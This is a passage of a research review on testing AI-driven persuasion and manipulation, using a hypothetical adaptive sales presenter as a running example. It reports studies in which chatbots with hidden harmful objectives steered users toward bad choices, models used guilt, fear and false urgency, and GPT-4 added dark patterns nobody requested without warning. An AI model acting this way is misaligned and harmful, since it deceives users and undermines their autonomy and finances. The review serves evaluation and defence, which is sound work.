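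The researchers measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and grouped people by where they started. Suppose the model is arguing for live facial recognition by the police. A woman who starts at 40 opposes it, so she can only count as a *belief flip*, which requires her to finish above 50. A man who starts at 60 already leans in favor, so he can only count as *belief strengthening*, which requires him to cover at least half the distance to 100 and reach 80. People who start at exactly 50 belong to the strengthening group. These thresholds make the results easy to count but discard information, because a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 5 to 45 isn't counted at all.

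Two tasks then tested whether people would act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser about using the same strategy for their own savings, and stake an extra $1 on it. The researchers said that a replay of past market data would double the dollar, return it or halve it. In health, people chose between a stronger supplement with more side effects and a milder one. They could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

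The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and no investment took place. They prevented participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look anything up. Afterwards, they used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood the deception. This design let people make choices that seemed to have consequences without losing their savings or taking an unsuitable supplement. But how people decide about one dollar is weak evidence of how they would decide about a pension.

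The table gives the odds ratio for each outcome compared with the flip cards, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Subject | Outcome | Model told to use cues | Model not told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy | Belief flipped | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy | Signed petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
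| Policy | Donated | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance | Belief flipped | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
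| Health | Belief flipped | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health | Paid for trial | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Among people whose first allocation went against its goal, 65 percent switched after talking to the version told to use cues, compared with 35 percent after the flip cards. The difference in behavior was smaller, with about 62 percent staking the extra dollar after that version and 52 percent after the cards. This difference is hard to interpret because the paper defines the outcome as staking the dollar on one's final strategy, which could be the opposite of what the model recommended. A conversation that made people more confident in their own judgment could therefore raise the figure.

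In one health result, however, the cards had more effect than the model. Among people who already leaned toward the supplement that the model was promoting, 58 percent strengthened their preference after reading the cards, compared with 50 percent after talking to the version without cue instructions. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. The model also performed worse than usual. On a five-point scale, participants rated this version's knowledge at 2.78 in health and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

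The health result shows how much an odds ratio depends on the comparison. The health odds ratio compares a conversation with six short cards, so none of the ratios in the table isolates the effect of adapting to a person's replies.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons, while the UK and the US did not differ significantly in 7 of 12. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to sign up for things and to give up money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A test of beliefs alone would therefore have ranked the countries differently from a test of actions. Because these comparisons pool the chat groups with the flip-card group, they show that the populations respond differently to the whole procedure, but not that AI has a greater effect in one country than in another.

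### How often the model used manipulative cues

The team also measured propensity in the policy conversations. Another language model read each reply and looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an out-group ("othering and maligning")
- doubt about the person's surroundings, such as the news media
- doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
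- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers had told Gemini to use cues and in 8.8 percent when they had not. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt.

The percentages depend on an imperfect judge, which was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples labeled by experts but matched human raters only 57 percent of the time on difficult cases. The 8.8 percent figure still matters because giving the model a goal was enough to produce some manipulative replies, and a seller could write a similar prompt without intending to manipulate anyone.

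Using more cues did not reliably lead to more success. In policy, the version told to use cues used them more than three times as often, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. The version told to use cues did significantly better on belief strengthening in finance and on both belief measures in health, but the team did not count cues in those topics.

Individual cues also gave mixed results. Othering and doubt about one's surroundings tended to occur in conversations where people moved toward the model's position, while fear and guilt tended to occur where they didn't. Guilt trips may still work, since a model that adapts may use them mainly on people who are already resisting. Testing this would take an experiment that randomly assigns the cue itself.

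Participants' impressions gave little indication of whether the chatbot had been told to manipulate them. In finance, they rated how far its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The version told to manipulate them scored 3.82 out of 5, and the other scored 3.80.

### What happens during the session

An adaptive system makes many choices during a session, but before-and-after measurement records only their net effect. Suppose Ana's rating of the meal plan starts at 40, jumps to 80 when the presenter frightens her, and settles at 60 once she has thought about it. Another viewer's rating climbs steadily from 40 to 60 while hearing about recipes. Both ratings rise by 20 points. If the presenter asks for payment when Ana is at 80, as a closed-loop system might learn to do, the sale depends on a peak that neither measurement captures.

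In PersuasionTrace, a research platform described in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rate their belief after every message from the persuader. GPT-5 argued for a statement if the person's initial agreement was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. The overall measure is (b_post − b_pre) × s, where b_pre and b_post are the person's first and last ratings, and s is 1 when GPT-5 argues for the statement and −1 when it argues against. Someone whose rating falls from 70 to 55 when GPT-5 argues against the statement scores +15.

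The researchers collected 255 completed rounds, each from a different person. They looked most closely at how beliefs changed during 84 of these rounds, and a clustering algorithm sorted those 84 people into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved by an average of about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved by an average of about 44 points, shifting a lot early on and then drifting partway back. The average across all 84 people, about 23 points, describes neither group well.

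This is early evidence. The researchers told the algorithm to find two groups, so it would have produced two from almost any data. Moore and colleagues say that total movement largely determined the split. The control group, which talked about an unrelated topic, had only nine people. Most rounds used text, and an audio version had 24 participants.

Asking also risks changing the belief. A person who has just typed "60" may stick to it to seem consistent, or may start to examine an argument they would otherwise not have questioned. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions can affect behavior, but all five of their groups answered them. A tester could randomly assign half the viewers to answer after every turn and half to answer only at the end. If the two halves end with similar beliefs and purchases, the questions probably had little effect. The tester could also ask each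 viewer only once, at a random moment, and combine the answers into an average path of belief over time, although this would hide the differences between people.

With adaptive video, the questions cause two further problems. Pausing the presenter gives Ana time to think, which may weaken the pressure under study. And if the system can see her answers, it gains a far better signal than her frown, so the tester has to hide them from it. Recording reactions continuously, as political researchers have long done during televised debates, avoids the pauses, but a running measure of approval doesn't show what Ana believes about the price.

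### Scoring harm against the viewer's own goals

Measures of belief and behavior show whether a system moved people toward its goal. The tester also needs a record of people's own goals to tell whether the system moved them away from those goals. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to collecting such a record in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, which reports an experiment with 233 people and assistants based on GPT-4o.

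Each participant took the role of a user with a written set of needs and rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. In the shopping scenarios, one option met the needs and the budget. The others were a product that probably didn't exist, one with expensive extra features, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Other participants received emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a close friend, where the best option was to address the problem actively and the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent, or blame oneself.

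One assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden objective of steering the participant toward a particular harmful option. Its instructions awarded 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best. A third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality scores.

In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the second assistant and 41.5 percent with the third, compared with 12.8 percent with the helpful one. The shopping figures were higher, but they differ within the paper. The results section gives 61.4 percent for the second assistant and 28.3 percent for the helpful one, while the abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8. The gap is large in both versions. The list of tactics made little difference, which is similar to the DeepMind finding that a hidden goal can be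 enough.

At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant still described it as helpful. In the shopping scenarios, 28.9 percent of those whose assistant had the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 9.7 percent in the emotional scenarios. The others may have missed such signs or noticed them without saying so.

The study is a weak measure of welfare because the needs belonged to an imaginary user. A participant who chose the expensive fitness tracker went against a budget in the script, but may have liked the extra features and had nothing to lose. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary users partly to protect participants, and they also excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness. The results show that a hidden objective can draw people away from a brief, but not how much money or wellbeing they would give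 up in their own lives.

A trial of Ana's presenter could use real goals instead. A week before the session, in a survey on several topics, Ana says she wants to spend no more than $60 on new subscriptions this month, to be able to cancel at any time, and to cook more at home. Scorers who don't know which pitch she saw then rate, from 0 to 10, how well each available choice fits those goals. Suppose a monthly plan scores 8, buying nothing scores 5, and the yearly plan scores 3. If Ana takes the yearly plan, her loss is 8 − 3 = 5.

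Viewer i's loss is Lᵢ = gᵢ(best) − gᵢ(chosen), where gᵢ measures how well an option fits that person's recorded goals. People often break their own budgets even without adaptive media, so the harm estimate is the average loss in the adaptive group minus the average loss in the comparison group.

This method can count learning as harm. Ana might discover during the pitch that the yearly plan includes advice on her son's allergy, and sensibly decide to spend more than she had intended. The tester can reduce this error by recording her broad aims as well as her limits, and by asking her again which plan she prefers a few weeks later, after giving her a neutral account of all the options. If she still prefers the yearly plan, the tester should report both scores, because her new preference could come from the facts or from the presenter.

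## Finding manipulative techniques in the material shown

A follow-up survey can record whether Ana regrets her subscription, but not how the presenter got her to buy it. To find that out, someone has to inspect what the presenter said and showed. Researchers have inspected ordinary websites this way since about 2010, when the designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for tricks that make people do things they didn't mean to, such as buying something.

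### Dark patterns on ordinary screens

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions of the term and found no single idea behind them. Some definitions require deception, for example, yet nagging is on many lists and can be entirely truthful. They suggest describing an interface by six attributes instead:

- asymmetric: some choices take more effort than others, as when "accept" is a large button and "decline" is several clicks away
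- restrictive: a choice that people should have is missing, as when they can subscribe online but must telephone to cancel
- disparate treatment: one group of users is worse off than another
- covert: people can't see how the design influences them
- deceptive: a false or misleading statement, or an omission, creates a false belief
- information hiding: necessary information is obscure or arrives late

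A recording of one session with Ana could reveal most of these, but not disparate treatment, which can only be detected by comparing viewers. Covert influence, such as the obesity statistic shown after Ana frowned, is also hard to spot without the sensor log.

The attributes describe a design but don't explain what is wrong with it, so the paper offers four normative lenses. Individual welfare covers lost money, lost privacy and wasted attention. Collective welfare covers damage to competition, price transparency and trust in honest sellers. Regulatory objectives cover designs that undermine a particular law, and individual autonomy covers designs that interfere with people's ability to act on their own reasons. Violations of legal rules are usually the easiest to measure, since a coder can check for features such as a pre-ticked consent box. Autonomy covers more of what worries people about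 dark patterns, but it is much harder to say where ordinary advertising ends and a violation begins.

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) is a good model for measuring how common these designs are. The researchers' software opened product pages, chose a size or color, added the item to the cart and proceeded to the checkout. It visited 53,180 product pages on 11,286 shopping sites and saved about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates and used an algorithm to group similar wording into 10,277 clusters, and one researcher narrowed these to 1,768 worth examining. Two researchers then coded a sample of 200 clusters. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74. After they resolved their disagreements, one researcher coded the rest.

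The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 percent of the sites studied. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393), messages about other shoppers' activity (313) and wording that shames people for declining (169). A low-stock message may be true, and a single visit can't show whether it is, so every four hours for five days the researchers revisited sites whose messages changed. They identified 234 deceptive patterns on 183 sites, including timers that restarted when they reached zero.

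The 11 percent figure is a lower bound. The crawler collected at most five product pages per site, and in a test on 100 product pages it reached the checkout from only 66. The analysis also used only text, so it would have missed a "decline" button in pale gray.

A count of dark patterns doesn't show whether they work. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested this by telling American adults, after a survey on privacy, that they had been enrolled in a data protection plan. The plan was fictitious, but participants were told it would be free at first and then have a monthly fee. People in the control group could simply accept or decline. The mild dark-pattern version recommended accepting and added extra steps to declining, with wording that implied people who declined didn't care about protecting their data. The aggressive version also made people sit through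 several screens about identity theft before they could decline.

About 11 percent of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26 percent of the mild group and 42 percent of the aggressive group. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated people. The aggressive version provoked a backlash, but the mild version was less likely to provoke one, a combination the University of Chicago Law School calls "insidious". An auditor who relies on complaints would therefore tend to miss the mild version, even though it more than doubled sign-ups.

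In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while messages telling people to act now made no detectable difference. The crawl had found 393 countdown timers and only nine trick questions. Text analysis probably misses subtle patterns more often than obvious ones, but the comparison still gives reason not to assume that the most frequent technique is the most harmful.

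### From web pages to generated replies

A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so it has no fixed set of screens to crawl as a website does. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 660 prompts, written by people and language models to elicit six kinds of behavior. Fourteen models answered the prompts, and three of them judged all 9,240 replies, including their own. On brand bias, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. Three people also labeled 1,680 examples. The table shows how often each behavior appeared and the range of kappas between the human labels and the three judges.

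| Pattern | What counts | Share of replies | Human–judge kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarizing it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
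| Brand bias | Favoring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Being untruthful to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

The average across the six was 48 percent, and individual models ranged from 30 to 61 percent. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the ranking. The prompts invite the behavior, so the 48 percent is not the rate in ordinary conversation. One of the user-retention prompts, for example, describes a miserable day and asks the chatbot to be a friend. Sneaking, the most common pattern, is among those on which people and judges agreed least.

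The categories would need revising before anyone used them on Ana's presenter. A friendly human face might count as anthropomorphization and user retention in every session, so those two categories wouldn't help to tell an honest presenter from a frightening one. The harmful generation category includes essays that promote starvation diets, written at the user's request, which may be dangerous without manipulating the user.

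Some techniques appear only at a particular moment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played the user and, after the app's fourth reply, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each of six apps, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These were saying that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, implying that leaving would hurt the app, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physically holding the user back.

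Across five of the apps, more than a third of farewells received at least one of these tactics in reply. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none. In controlled chats with American adults, manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye as a neutral reply. The extra messages came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measured only engagement might count an angry reply as a success, although the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app.

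Other researchers have adapted the list of patterns to particular uses. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, a 2026 study of co-writing, looks for sycophancy, unrequested moralizing, softening of strong emotion, repetitive loops and excessive attachment to an initial idea. *SusBench* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 consistently built websites with dark patterns that the developer hadn't requested, and gave no warning about them. A seller's site could therefore contain dark patterns that nobody chose. If a model built a new checkout page for each viewer, an auditor who examined one page would learn little about the next.

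### Coding a session step by step

A tester studying an adaptive presenter should first choose the unit of analysis. A single turn, meaning everything the presenter says and shows before the viewer next responds, suits cues such as a false deadline. Pairing the viewer's reaction with the presenter's next turn is better for finding out what triggers a cue. Coders can identify some patterns only from the whole session. They should work from video, because a transcript leaves out a hurt look or a worried tone of voice.

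The next step is to write a codebook, which should define each cue and give a clear example and a similar case that doesn't count. "The offer ends tonight" is false urgency only if the offer doesn't end tonight, so the coders need the seller's terms. Coders should be able to give a turn several labels or none. The tester should try the codebook on a few dozen sessions, revise it, and freeze it before the coders label the sessions used for the results.

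At least two people should then code the same sample of sessions, in random order, without knowing which version of the presenter they are watching or what the viewer bought. A coder who knows that Ana regretted her purchase may find pressure in an innocent sentence. The coders can first label the presenter's material alone, then see the viewer's reactions and the sensor log and judge whether the cue responded to a weakness. Keeping the two sets of labels separate shows how much the second judgment depends on the log.

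To check the coders' agreement, the tester can calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each find guilt appeals in 10 of 100 turns, but only five of those turns are the same. They agree on 90 turns, but they would agree on 82 by chance alone (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The same gap appears in DarkBench, where the Gemini judge matched the human labels for sycophancy 89 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.27.

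Manipulation in conversation is hard to code, even for people who have studied it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had two team members label 100 replies from a chatbot built to manipulate, and the kappas for their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. The team agreed much more closely when classifying how users responded to the chatbot. Three coders refined a codebook on 30 conversations and coded another 20 independently, reaching 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that allows for more than two coders. They then divided the remaining 188 among themselves.

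A language model can label far more sessions than people can, but the tester has to check it against human labels that played no part in writing its instructions. In the pilot by Smith and colleagues, a model judge barely agreed with the human coders, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.11. The tester should report the judge's errors separately for each cue. If h is the share of real cues that it catches and f is the share of clean turns that it wrongly flags, then

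estimated true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (h − f)

A judge that catches 80 percent of real cues and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean turns might flag 9 percent of all turns. The estimated true rate is then (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 5 percent, and more than half of the flagged turns are clean. False flags matter at rates as low as the 8.8 percent that Akbulut and colleagues reported for a model with no instruction to use cues. The tester should also check the judge separately on the adaptive and fixed versions. If the adaptive presenter phrases its guilt appeals more subtly, the judge may miss more of them and make that version appear less manipulative than it is.

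### Patterns spread over turns and viewers

*AI Watchdog* (2026), which presents interfaces for defending users, contrasts static dark patterns such as countdown timers with manipulation that a language model can tailor to the user in real time. An audit may therefore not find the pattern on any single screen. When Ana asks about cancelling, the presenter could promise to explain shortly, talk about her children's favorite meals, and answer a second question with a joke. If it then asks for payment, it has hidden necessary information from her, although each turn seems harmless. Session codes can catch this by recording whether she heard the cancellation terms before paying, or how many times the presenter repeated a request she had refused.

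A pattern may also reach only a few viewers. If a presenter uses a fear appeal on 5 percent of them, an auditor who watches n randomly chosen sessions has a 0.95ⁿ chance of missing it. That chance is 36 percent after 20 sessions and falls below 5 percent only after 59. This calculation assumes that the auditor samples from the real audience. If the presenter uses the fear appeal when viewers look worried, and the auditor's testers all look relaxed, a thousand sessions may not reveal it.

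The tester therefore needs to vary what might trigger a cue, as De Freitas and colleagues did by saying goodbye. Viewers could hesitate over the price, mention a debt or try to leave. A tester who recruits viewers should include enough people with each relevant trait or circumstance to compare the groups. For a service already in use, the tester needs logs of what each viewer saw to make the same comparison.

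Even in a large sample, an average rate can hide manipulation concentrated on a few viewers. Suppose 100 viewers each watch 20 turns, and coders find 40 guilt appeals. The rate is 2 percent of turns whether 40 viewers heard one each or four heard ten each. The tester should also report how many viewers encountered each cue, how often, and what those viewers had in common.

### Can a score from text alone measure manipulation?

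A reliable automatic score would avoid much of this labor. In October 2026, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, proposed a "manipulation coefficient" that runs from 0 to 1. It belongs to a method that rewrites a text to make it more manipulative. The method looks for the version that maximizes

expected persuasion strength − λ × change in meaning − γ × unnatural wording

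where λ and γ set the size of the two penalties. The coefficient comes from the gradient, which is roughly how steeply a score changes as the text moves through a numerical space of meanings. Steepness isn't the same as height, and the paper doesn't give enough of the calculation to show why a steep gradient should mean a more manipulative text.

The researchers had 120 participants each complete 12 tasks with replies that appealed to authority, urgency, popularity or the common good, or with neutral replies. They measured the effect with an index that combined compliance with the AI's suggestion, trust and emotional reaction. The index averaged 0.22 for neutral replies and 0.58 for appeals to authority. For those appeals, it rose from 0.41 at low values of the coefficient to 0.74 at high values. The paper reports the correlation between the coefficient and the index as 0.71 in one place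 and 0.90 in another. The higher figure may come from averaged data, which would hide differences between people.

This is evidence that the coefficient tracks people's responses to texts from the researchers' own optimizer, but it doesn't validate the coefficient as a measure of manipulation in other texts. The neutral replies are also too easy a comparison, because a forceful, honest argument might raise compliance too. A better test would have blind coders label honest and manipulative material from several other sources, matched for persuasiveness. The coefficient would then have to distinguish the two kinds and predict which viewers ended up believing something false or buying something that went against their goals.

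Even a coefficient that passed would give the obesity statistic the same score whether the presenter was answering Ana's question or exploiting her anxiety. The score could help choose which sessions people should examine, but it can't replace the log.

### Revealing the tactics to viewers

Researchers can also use labels as an experimental treatment. If a technique's influence depends on people not noticing it, pointing it out should weaken that influence. Smith and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 488 American adults, who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful objective, such as steering them toward high-risk decisions, and could use 17 manipulative tactics.

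Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the wording highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. The tags came from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, because text classifiers had worked badly in the pilot. An outside auditor would rarely have access to such a plan.

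Participants with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's objective on a 100-point belief scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with DISARM. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 percent interval 7.9 to 16.3). DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among participants with the ordinary window. But they challenged its motives in under 5 percent of their messages and offered no resistance in about 40 percent.

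The experiment can't show that the tags themselves caused the result, since a general warning that the chatbot might be manipulative could have had much the same effect. Adding a group that received only the warning, and another that saw tags on randomly chosen replies, would help to distinguish these explanations. The study also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it's unclear how often the interface would discourage people from following good advice.

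Adaptation also makes the result harder to interpret, because the chatbot had instructions to back off when someone resisted. Users who pushed back after reading a tag may therefore have faced a milder chatbot, which could account for part of the 12-point difference. To estimate the effect of disclosure alone, a tester could show two groups the same recording of Ana's presenter, with the tags on screen for only one group.

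## How much personalization has changed minds so far

A tester planning a trial of Ana's presenter has to guess the size of the effect, because it determines how many viewers the trial needs. If 20 percent of viewers subscribe after the fixed pitch and adaptation raises that to 30 percent, the trial needs about 290 viewers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If adaptation raises it only to 21 percent, the trial needs about 25,600 in each group.

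Experiments on personalized persuasion are the best available evidence on what to expect. In the largest, personalization added about half a point on a 100-point scale. But most of these experiments tested static tailoring, which relies on a profile alone. A small benefit from knowing a viewer's age and number of children doesn't establish how much a system would gain from detecting that she hesitated over a price. Much of the evidence also comes from models that are now several generations old.

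### Early signs of an advantage

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported four studies with 1,788 people. Messages that ChatGPT wrote to match a psychological profile, such as the recipient's personality or values, had significantly more influence than messages that weren't personalized. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports a similar result for ten real political ads from Facebook. A language model scored how much each ad would appeal to people high in openness to experience, a personality trait. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants tended to rate an ad as more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness score. Because participants only rated the ads, the matched ads may not have changed anyone's mind.

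In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, in a live debate with either another participant or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

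When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant came to agree more with the opponent's side were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people without profiles (95 percent interval 26.0 to 160.7). This widely quoted figure combines the effect of replacing the human opponent with GPT-4 and the effect of adding the profile. Without the profile, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 21.9 percent over a human opponent, and the interval for that estimate includes zero. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the profile alone raised the odds by an estimated 49 percent.

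The original article described that increase as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07. The corrected text puts the increase at 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent. The study is still good evidence that GPT-4 with a profile could out-argue an ordinary person in a short debate, but it can't show that the profile was the reason. Human debaters with the same profiles did no better than those without them.

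GPT-4 also had little room to use the profile, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences in each of the three stages of the debate. The researchers compared features such as emotional tone and analytical language and found hardly any difference between its replies with and without the profile.

### Larger studies with little or no gain

In a much larger test with 8,587 people, Hackenburg and Margetts found that giving GPT-4 the reader's demographic details did not make its political messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz, who had worked on the ChatGPT studies, then warned against treating the null result as conclusive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one prompting method, and their original article had said that later models or other methods might do better.

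Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailoring and conversation within the same experiments. In May 2024, they recruited 1,862 Americans for a study on immigration and 1,819 for one on what schools teach. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's characteristics and beliefs
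- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

Compared with the control groups, the treatments generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the tailored message nor the direct conversation did better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. The researchers estimated that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller advantage.

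This experiment is more relevant to Ana's presenter than most because it included conversation. GPT-4 could adapt within a session by answering what people wrote, but it did no better than one fixed, generic message. The exchanges lasted a few minutes at most, though. Argyle and colleagues also found that the core arguments were similar across all four treatments, so the conversations may have given people little they couldn't get from the generic message.

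In some conversations, the model's position shifts more than the person's. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, assigned 266 people to read a static statement, debate a standard chatbot or debate a personalized one that had information about their background and opinions. Across 50 controversial topics, people's opinions barely moved, while the chatbots' arguments drifted toward the participants' side. Both shifts were larger with the personalized chatbot. A shift on either side was most likely after a participant told a personal story.

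A system that adapts to someone may therefore move toward that person's position. If Ana's presenter started to agree with her that $120 was too much, a trial might show that adaptation had no effect on sales, even though it had changed the pitch a great deal. The tester should record both the system's position and the viewer's at each turn.

### What added more than personalization

The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

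The researchers tried three methods of personalization. In the simplest, they added the person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about the person, such as age and party affiliation. In the third, they used the same information to train a separate model, called a reward model, to choose among possible replies. None of the methods added more than one point in any of the experiments.

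The table shows the average gains from personalization and other changes in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals where the paper gives them. For comparison, a conversation without personalization moved opinions by 8.5 points on average.

| Change | Compared with | Added persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods combined | The same approach without personal information | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
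| Conversation with GPT-4o | A 200-word message from GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | Instructions only to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Reward model added to open-source models | The same models without it | 2.32 |
| Reward model added to leading commercial models | The same models without it | 0.63 |
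| Training on successful past conversations | The same models without it | 0.26 (not significant) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | The smaller amount | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |

The reward model is the closest of these to an adaptive presenter. Before each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the reward model predicted would change the person's belief most, given the conversation so far. The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. This is a closed loop, because the person's own words affect which reply is chosen. But some of the gain may come from replies that would have persuaded anyone, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of tailoring replies to the person.

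The advantage of conversation is similarly ambiguous, because it may come partly from people receiving more information. A nine-minute exchange gives a model time to make many more claims than a 200-word message, and the number of checkable claims was the best predictor of persuasion in the study. Among the eight prompting strategies, those that produced more claims tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.77, although the interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The amount of information could also explain why Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation when the arguments were much the same.

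These gains came with lower accuracy. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81 percent of the models' claims accurate overall. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version's accuracy was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor.

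The extra persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. More likely, a model that packs in as many facts as possible runs out of true ones. Training a sales presenter to persuade could therefore make it less truthful even if nobody asks it to lie, so a trial should check the accuracy of its claims as well as count its sales.

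The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalization would raise the effect to 15.9 points, from 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the estimate was 26.1 points. The models made about 22 claims per conversation in these conditions, and 30 percent were inaccurate. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, but this measures the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how long the extra half-point from personalization lasts.

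### Newer models and longer memories

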